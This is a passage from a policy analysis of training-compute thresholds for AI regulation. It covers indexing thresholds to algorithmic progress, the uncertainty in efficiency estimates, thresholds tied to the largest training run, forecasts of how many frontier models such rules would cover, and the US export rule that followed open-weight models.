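The draft relies even more on slowing algorithmic progress. It would restrict research that makes training much more efficient and limit monitored runs to approved techniques. If this worked, h would become very long and the thresholds would rarely have to fall. MIRI set the ban at 10^24 FLOP partly to leave room for progress before the treaty takes effect, which it expected to take one or two years. That margin is small, because DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match it after one year, and MIRI thinks recent progress has been much faster.

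### Old models

The law can compare each model with the threshold that applied when it was trained, to avoid covering old models whose abilities have not changed. It would then cover a model trained at time s with compute C only if C is greater than T(s).

The drafter still has to decide which date counts. The release date would be easy to check, but a delayed release could unexpectedly bring a model under the rules, and protection against theft should start before release. Using the date when training began would avoid both problems, although regulators would have to rely more on company records.

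The MIRI draft treaty would let people keep using models that predate it, including the 50 to 100 that were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Any further training of these models would count as post-training, which the treaty would ban above 10^23 FLOP. An indexed law could similarly treat an old model as new once its further training used more compute than a tenth of the current threshold.

Some improvements, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, need almost no training. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for these by setting the original threshold about ten times lower.

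Other old models may have been above the threshold from the start and proved harmless. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some duties if it has not contributed materially to a particular risk after months of use, or if people have stopped using it. A temporary exemption would be safer than a permanent one, because later improvements could make the model more dangerous.

### Small developers

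Scharre's projections show how quickly an indexed threshold would cover smaller companies. Matching a 10^26 model from 2024 would cost a developer $155 million in computation in 2024, about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. Crossing an indexed threshold that started at 10^26 in 2024 would cost the same. Crossing a fixed 10^26 threshold would still cost about $30 million in 2029.

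Regulators would also have more work. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval for frontier models, warns that the growing number of firms could make approvals slower and less reliable even if the threshold stayed the same. An index would add to this workload each time it lowered the threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter duties for small developers as an alternative to a full exemption, such as filing some of the reports without carrying out the same evaluations. They would also combine paperwork for similar models, though rules against particular dangerous uses could still apply to each one. Combining paperwork could save a lot of work under an index, because many newly covered models would have abilities that evaluators had already studied in larger ones. Regulators would still need an inexpensive test to confirm that models are similar, since two models with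 the same average score can differ in a dangerous skill.

### Where the fall should stop

Without a floor, the threshold would eventually fall low enough to cover home computers. MIRI estimates that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A home computer with a fifth of an H100's speed could perform about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by running nonstop at full speed for a year. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would fall to that level in a little over nine years if it halved every eight months, or a little over four years if it fell by a factor of ten each year. *The Closing Window* concludes that rules based on compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be morally wrong to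 try.

Ordinary research would come under the rules much earlier. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of this size to a well-funded university laboratory's. At full speed, such a cluster needs about a week for 10^22 FLOP, ten weeks for 10^23 and two years for 10^24. MIRI chose 10^22 as its monitoring threshold because hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but a university laboratory could cross it several times a month. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so a floor at that level would exempt most academic work.

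That protection would weaken as chips improved. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a run that costs $1 million today will cost about $300,000 in three years. A floor set in dollars would avoid this, but regulators would need reliable prices for computation.

Once the threshold reaches the floor, it has the same weakness as any fixed threshold. A threshold that starts at 10^26 would reach a floor of 10^24 in about four and a half years if it halves every eight months, or in two years if it falls tenfold each year. Lawmakers could require the agency to plan, at least a year before that point, how it will find dangerous models trained with less compute than the floor. At the faster rate, the agency would have to finish that plan within a year of the law taking effect.

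## Can algorithmic progress be measured well enough to move a legal line?

Researchers agree that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, but not on how much less. Estimates of the yearly reduction published since 2024 range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. A regulator can conclude from them that a fixed threshold will let through more capable models over time. An index needs a much more exact rate, because its formula compounds any error each year.

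### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it from data on many models' size, training data, release date and test results. They fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date. If newer models do better than older ones trained with the same compute, researchers attribute the difference to algorithmic progress and calculate how much extra compute would have given an older model the same improvement.

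Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this method in the study of 231 language models that produced the 8.4-month halving time. They had collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, but the rest lacked some of the necessary data. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

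L = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y0))

L is the prediction error, Y is the year, Y0 is a reference year, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data. If a and b are positive, both errors shrink over time even when N and D stay the same.

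Progress doubles the value of a parameter every T_N = (α ÷ a) × ln 2 years and the value of a token every T_D = (β ÷ b) × ln 2 years. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up, and the halving time T for compute follows from

1 ÷ T = 1 ÷ T_N + 1 ÷ T_D

If T_N were 24 months and T_D 12 months, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, close to the preferred version's 8.4, but their 95% interval was wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months compared with 4.5 to 14.3. Several equations fit the data almost equally well, so the choice of equation adds uncertainty that the preferred version's interval doesn't include.

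### What the uncertainty does to a threshold

With the interval rounded to 5 to 14 months, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP could end up in very different places after three years:

| Halving time | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 70B (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) would be covered under the first two halving times and exempt under the third. One trained with as much as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) would be covered only under the first. Without rounding, the range widens to the 45-fold one mentioned earlier, mostly because the short end of the exact interval is half a month shorter.

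The interval has also widened since 2024. Epoch AI's essay on the drivers of AI progress reports that a recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at about threefold a year but put the range at 1.5- to 64-fold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP lowered at those two rates for three years would end at 3 × 10^25 or 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Developers increased compute while adopting better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. According to the essay, the researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

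### Newer estimates from released models

A single benchmark, or standard test, soon becomes too easy to show progress over many years. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same approach.

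To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return to extra compute and b the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

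This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold gain. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.6 × 10^24 at the fourfold rate and 1.25 × 10^22 at the 20-fold rate. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their range across all three generations was 1- to 50-fold.

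MIRI's estimate uses fewer assumptions. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, which shows how fast the compute requirement fell. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The results for single levels ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold. Leaving out two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16. After three years, a threshold lowered 44-fold a year would be more than twice as high as one lowered 57-fold a year.

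The author put more trust in an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic commenting on the post called the method unreliable but made a similar forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the critic expected a model with about the same score to need 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, a 13-fold drop. The critic's 80% interval was roughly 4- to 60-fold.

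### Newer estimates from experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because researchers can change one and hold the other constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the kind of model common before the transformer, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold.

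The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and combined it with their other results to estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study.

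Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data as well as methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text, then trained different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. With both, the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year, halving about every 18 months.

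The table converts each central estimate into a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and Patel and Han's is one standard deviation.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small runs | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
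| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2–50 | 10^23 |
| MIRI | All training, overall guess | 20-fold | 2–200 | 1.25 × 10^22 |

### Why the estimates differ

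Estimates differ partly because small experiments miss gains that appear only in large training runs. Patel and Han give this as one reason for their low figure. If gains depend on scale, a law with one threshold at 10^23 FLOP and another at 10^26 would need a separate rate for each.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers choose as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models with two baselines. Against LSTMs, efficiency improves by about 63% a year, because larger runs get more out of the transformer design. Against ordinary transformers, the compute saving stays at a factor of two as the models grow, so the annual rate is zero. An index based on the LSTM comparison would lower a 10^26 threshold to 2.3 × 10^25 in three years, while one based on the transformer comparison would leave it unchanged. For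 a law, the sensible baseline is whatever methods developers were using when the original threshold seemed right.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if new methods help mainly when compute also grows, progress could slow once training runs stop growing. A schedule based on past progress would then lower the threshold too fast. The evidence for this dependence on compute is suggestive but thin. As Epoch AI's essay points out, Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP in their experiments, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is at least 100 million times higher. According to the essay, better data more likely explains the recent gains in capability that came without much extra training compute.

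Training after the main run accounts for another part of the gap. The 2024 study excluded this later training. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, and Epoch AI estimates that early ones improved on some science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. These models also use more computation for each answer, so part of the computing has moved from training to use.

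Smaller models can also learn from the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a huge efficiency gain if the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate to isolate the final training run. Excluding them makes little sense for a threshold meant to cover dangerous models, since a distilled model with a dangerous ability is no safer than any other model with that ability.

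The choice of benchmark matters as much. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates based on earlier models still fit later ones with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising. A threshold indexed to the four stable benchmarks would therefore hardly move, while one indexed to mathematics would keep falling.

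Patel and Han saw a similar effect in their training data. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, looked worse than an older set of ordinary web pages. Their benchmark consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions, which may not test knowledge of code or law.

Because of these differences, not all the estimates in the table measure what an index should track. MIRI separates progress at the frontier from "catch-up", which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. A falling threshold has to follow catch-up, including distillation and later training. The high estimates come closest to measuring catch-up, so a law that used the familiar figure of threefold a year would probably lower its threshold too slowly. But the high estimates are also the least precise.

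### Sudden jumps

These annual rates are all averages, so they don't show jumps such as the transformer's 7.2-fold saving, which the 2024 study estimated with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That study's method cannot give reliable rates for short periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

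An agency would want to know quickly if algorithmic progress sped up. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting this. When all models began to improve twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. If a rule lowered the threshold every time the method reported an acceleration, it would often impose new duties because of noise.

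Averaging over several years would reduce false alarms, but the index would then react more slowly to real jumps. Suppose efficiency improves threefold in each of two years and tenfold in the third. The three-year average is 4.5-fold, so the third update would leave the threshold more than twice as high as it should be.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell what caused a jump in capability. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses the sharp rise that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". A larger training run was another likely cause, according to the article. Without knowing how much compute Anthropic used, nobody outside the company can say how much of the jump was an efficiency gain.

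### Secrecy and the cost of experiments

Erben and colleagues also had little published data to work with when they advised the European Commission. Among developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute, so the team relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

Access to a company helps, but it may not produce evidence that others can check. In 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other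 companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

A government agency could require companies to hand over such data, and the agency could then publish only the resulting rate. Companies would have to follow a threshold based on their competitors' secret data, which they could not examine if they wanted to challenge the threshold.

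Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of regulators funding their own experiments. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, one of Patel and Han's largest runs would cost about $7. Training all 49 combinations of their seven recipes and seven text collections would cost about $340,000 at 10^22 FLOP each, $34 million at 10^24 and $3.4 billion at 10^26. These figures exclude staff, repeat runs and the search for good settings.

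A regulator could afford experiments at 10^22 FLOP, which would show whether the trends from smaller runs continue over another three orders of magnitude. These experiments would still use far less compute than the legal threshold. Unless companies shared their methods, the regulator could test only public ones and would probably underestimate what the leading developers can do.

Public competitions offer a cheaper source of data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Everyone has the same target and hardware, so results are easy to compare. But participants can also win by making the chips work faster, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

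### What an official index would need

An official index would first need a legal definition of what it measures. Researchers can report several results under different definitions, but a legal threshold has to be a single number. For a falling threshold, the index could measure the least compute any developer has used to match a named group of models from the base date. The definition would have to include later training and say how to count the compute behind synthetic data and distillation.

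The agency would also need tests that stay comparable over time. It should keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train models to do well on them. Before replacing a test, it should give the old and new versions to the same models. Price statisticians face a similar problem when they replace goods in a consumer price index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, took two other useful precautions by working from a frozen copy of the Epoch index and checking its results against other rankings.

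The tests should match the danger the law addresses. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A threshold aimed at cyberattacks should therefore follow a measure of cyber ability, even though that measure relies on fewer tests and is noisier.

Market prices for using AI models would be easier to collect than data about training, but they don't directly measure progress in training efficiency. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of using a model with a given ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and level. Much of that comes from cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. One estimate that adjusts for hardware puts the efficiency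 gain for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 3.2-fold a year. Even that figure describes the cost of running a model, so it could mislead a regulator about the cost of training one.

Developers would have to report compute and test results in a standard form, and auditors would have to check them. Otherwise, a company would have a reason to withhold its most efficient training run, since reporting it could lower the threshold for its own future models. A private research group cannot force developers to disclose this data, and a law that relies on the group's figures may face legal challenges.

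Official figures also need a procedure for corrections. Whitfill found a bug in the code behind the 2024 estimate. It changed the numbers only slightly, but even a small correction could matter to a developer close to the threshold. The agency should publish its code and let outside researchers test it before a figure takes effect.

Finally, the law would have to specify what to do when the estimate is uncertain. The low ends of the intervals are closer together than the central estimates. Epoch AI and MIRI both put the low end at twofold a year, and the original interval from 2024 starts at 1.8. A legislature could therefore halve the threshold each year as a minimum and let an agency lower it further when it has better evidence. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. Developers could plan around that schedule. But if the true rate of progress were tenfold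 a year and the agency made no further cuts, the threshold would be 125 times too high after those three years.

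## How would a threshold tied to the largest training run work?

To tie a threshold to the largest training runs, a regulator would find out how much compute those runs used and set the threshold a fixed distance below them. This requires no estimate of algorithmic progress and is easier to calculate than an index, but the result depends on what a handful of companies do and disclose. Whether the threshold should rise at all depends on the rule's purpose, though this approach fits the EU's definition of systemic-risk models, which compares them with "the most advanced" ones.

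### Three versions

The simplest version is a fraction of the largest run:

T = f × Cmax

Here Cmax is the compute of the largest run so far and f is the fraction. Erben and colleagues use one-tenth as their example. A rank rule instead covers the N largest models, so the threshold is the size of the Nth largest run. A trend rule takes a fraction of a line fitted to the leading models of several years:

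T(t) = f × C0 × r^t

C0 is the trend's starting value, r is its yearly growth and t is the time in years. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the trend, which they consider sturdier than any single training run.

Suppose developers have trained seven large models, using 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.7 and 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Another developer then finishes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the threshold just before and after that run.

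| Rule | Threshold before (FLOP) | Models covered | Threshold after (FLOP) | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^24 | 6 of 7 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 of 8 |
| Five largest models | 10^25 | 5 of 7 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 of 8 |
| One-tenth of a trend now at 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 6 of 7 | 5 × 10^24 | 7 of 8 |

The first rule stops covering the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the model itself has not changed. The rank rule continues to cover it until two more larger models appear. If the trend rises fivefold a year, the trend rule continues to cover it for about 13 months.

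Something very similar happened in February 2025 with Grok-3. Until then, the largest run in Epoch AI's data was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would have risen about ninefold with Grok-3, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the previous July, would have fallen just below it. Based on Parekh's figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would now be close to 10^26 FLOP.

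The law can soften the effect of a changing threshold by comparing each model with the threshold in force when its developer trained it. A model's status then stays the same whether the threshold later falls or rises. After a rise, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would still be covered, and only later models of its size would be exempt. Without such a rule, a developer could stop guarding a model against theft on the day a competitor announced a larger one. Ending that duty makes little sense while the model is still dangerous, though it may be reasonable to end a duty to run tests that the developer has already completed.

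### How many models would it cover?

The main attraction for a regulator is a predictable workload. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the number of models above fixed thresholds and the number near the largest run:

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year-end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year-end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
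|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each cell shows the median, with the 90% interval in brackets. A narrower band, within a factor of about three of the largest run, would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and a wider one, within a factor of about 32, would cover 20 to 24.

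The table exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of threshold because the figures for fixed thresholds include every model released so far, while the last column includes only new ones. In 2028, the median total above 10^25 FLOP grows by 48, about three times the 15 new models near the frontier. A frontier-relative law that covered models permanently would add about 60 over the four years.

Kumar and Manning started with Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had more than 450 entries with compute estimates. The database includes influential models and any that cost over $1 million to train or have over a million monthly users. They fitted their forecast to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models take some months to appear in the database.

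The method first projects the total compute available for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use implied growth of 3.4-fold a year. The method gives the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for a weighted average of 4.1-fold a year. It then assigns 40% of the total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

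The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years the division closely followed

A(m) = m^k

where m is a model's size as a fraction of that year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run receive 10% of the compute, and those within a factor of ten of it receive the other 90%.

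Finally, they assumed that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. A program drew models at random from each size range until it had used up the compute, and repeated the whole forecast 1,000 times.

A simplified version of this calculation explains why the count near the frontier is so steady. Let s be the largest run's share of the year's training compute. If a typical model in the top band is smaller than the largest run by a factor of √10, the number of models in the band is roughly

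n ≈ 0.9 × √10 ÷ s ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

The formula no longer includes total compute, so the count depends on how concentrated training is. At a share of 5% the formula gives about 57 models, and at 50% about 6. Kumar and Manning drew this share, s, from the same range in every future year, so their steady median follows largely from that assumption.

The largest model's actual share of a year's compute has varied a lot. GPT-3 used 46% of the compute in the database for 2020, and Minerva 540B used 15% for 2022. GPT-4o, the largest model of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used only about 10%. For 2024, the forecasting program gives a median of 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest, twice the figure for later years.

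### How far to trust the forecast

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023. All the actual counts fell within the 90% intervals, including those for models near the frontier, but the intervals were wide. Kumar and Manning had also built the method partly on data from those years, so this was not a test on new evidence. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator that had hired staff for a steady 9 or 10 would have had twice the expected work in 2021.

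The result for the end of 2024 is closer to a real test. The program predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model themselves.

The database leaves out many smaller models, which makes the medians for fixed thresholds too low. When Kumar and Manning gave smaller models a larger share of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359. Under the simplified formula, the same change lowers the count near the frontier by only about a sixth. The frontier-relative rule has an advantage here because it depends mainly on large models that are already publicly known. The paper's other sensitivity checks need care because its appendix prints identical numbers for two different changes in assumptions, and at least one set is probably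 a mistake.

None of these counts directly gives the number of regulated models, because some models never reach the European or American market, and companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own.

In May 2025, Epoch AI used the same database but a different method to project that 11 models in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, up from a historical median of 3. This is lower than Kumar and Manning's figure partly because Epoch AI extrapolates from 2010, when few developers trained large models. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later refinements, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models to 56, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run might not keep the number of covered models manageable.

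The two forecasts agree more closely on fixed thresholds in the near term. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's is about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. In April 2025 there were only two public models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the current number may be toward the low end of these forecasts, but developers publish too little to be sure.

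### When one company's run changes everyone's duties

Erben and colleagues object that a threshold tied to the largest run makes planning difficult. Training takes two to six months, and a competitor could move the threshold in the meantime. But if the law uses the largest run to date, the threshold will normally only rise. A developer that prepares for today's threshold may spend money on duties that later stop applying, but it will not face new ones without warning. The threshold could fall, however, if the estimate for the record run were corrected downward or if the law counted only recent runs.

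The regulator can also limit how often the threshold moves. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would set the threshold based on the largest existing model and apply it to everything trained over the next three months. For reviews every six months, Erben and colleagues would allow in advance for a doubling of the largest run and publish non-binding projections so developers could see roughly where the threshold was heading.

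Their second objection is that leading companies could time their announcements to influence the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the largest publicly known run, which is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one company has secretly completed a run of 10^27. Announcing that run would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 and free the company's own medium-sized models from the rules. The company could instead stay silent to keep smaller competitors subject to the rules. A company could also count its operations generously to raise the threshold, whereas the usual worry is that developers will report too little.

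Training a useless model just to raise the threshold would be expensive, since a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. But developers could time their announcements to influence the threshold at no cost, so a law would have to require them to report large runs whether or not they announce them. Erben and colleagues see the same risk of strategic disclosure when experts review the threshold, so it is not a reason to prefer reviews. However, experts, unlike a formula, can ignore a suspicious data point.

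A threshold tied to the largest training run can still work if some runs are secret. Epoch AI's database includes only models that the public knows about, and there is often a delay between training and release. If the law uses the same kind of list, hidden runs leave the threshold lower than it would otherwise be, so the rules cover more models. A regulator with reporting powers would also learn of most record runs, since any run large enough to set a record is already above the threshold. The gaps would be foreign runs and, if the reporting duty begins at release, models that companies use only internally.

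A smaller problem is that a published threshold could reveal confidentially reported information. If the threshold is exactly one-tenth of the largest run, anyone can multiply it by ten to learn that run's size. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure but make the threshold slightly less accurate.

A single unusually large run is harder to deal with, because a threshold set at one-tenth of its compute can exempt most of the field. Grok-3, for example, used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, the largest model of the previous year. A threshold based on an average of several runs moves much less. If the regulator uses the geometric mean of the ten largest runs and one of them becomes ten times larger, the mean rises by only 26%.

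The rank rule also resists outliers, but it needs a strict definition of a separate model. If five refinements of the same base model count as five separate models, one developer can fill half of a top-ten list and push competitors off it. Developers also can't work out their rank before training unless they know what everyone else is planning, whereas with a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run, they need to know only the size of that run.

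### What if the largest runs stop growing?

If the record for the largest training run stops rising, a threshold at one-tenth of it becomes fixed and drifts as any fixed threshold does. The number of models near the frontier could then fall or rise. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, disappointing results lead investors to hold back, and only one or two developers keep training at the largest scale, leaving 3 models near the frontier each year. But if the leaders pause while others catch up, the number grows, as it did in 2024.

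The trend rule fails more seriously because the fitted line keeps rising after the runs stop growing. If the line rises fivefold a year and the largest run does not grow, a threshold that starts at one-tenth of that run will pass it in about 17 months, and the law will then cover no models.

A milder form of this may already have occurred. A trend line that passed through 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and rose fivefold a year would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by September 2026, four times Parekh's figure for GPT-6 Astra. A threshold set at one-tenth of that line would be 4 × 10^26, more than 40% of the largest known run, and would leave out some models that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest actual run would cover. A law based on a trend therefore needs frequent recalculation and a cap on the threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest actual run.

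### Capable models that use less compute

Erben and colleagues consider the most critical objection to a frontier-relative threshold to be that it may miss models that reach similar capabilities with less compute. Defining the threshold by a fraction, a rank or a trend doesn't fix this, because all three measure only the amount of training compute.

In late 2026 the gap looks large. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would be just under 10^26 FLOP. Depending on the exact figures, it could leave out some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier that year, because a competitor used more compute. Lowering the threshold to one-hundredth, or about 10^25 FLOP, would help for a while, but the rule would no longer cover a short, predictable list of models.

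One reply is that the threshold does not have to cover every dangerous model if an official can add others by name. This works if the official can find out about them. A developer below the threshold might have no duty to report anything, so the official would often have to rely on test results published after a model's release.

Partly because of these problems, Erben and colleagues lean toward ongoing assessment by a permanent body of experts instead of an automatic formula. They accept that this requires more staff and gives companies less certainty than scheduled reviews.

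### The American rule that followed open models

The United States came close to using a different kind of moving reference point. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework introduced export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would normally have refused licenses for countries outside a short list of allies.

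The rule exempted open-weight models, and it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The reasoning was that anyone who wanted a model for harmful purposes could download the open one, and would have no reason to steal something weaker. In effect, the threshold was

T = the larger of 10^26 and Copen

where Copen is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced open-weight model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. When the rule appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the fixed figure was the one that mattered at first.

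The threshold would have followed the best openly available model, which suits a rule against theft better than a fraction of the largest run does. If the largest run had grown tenfold while open models did not improve, the threshold would have stayed the same, and a rival's spending would not have exempted any closed model.

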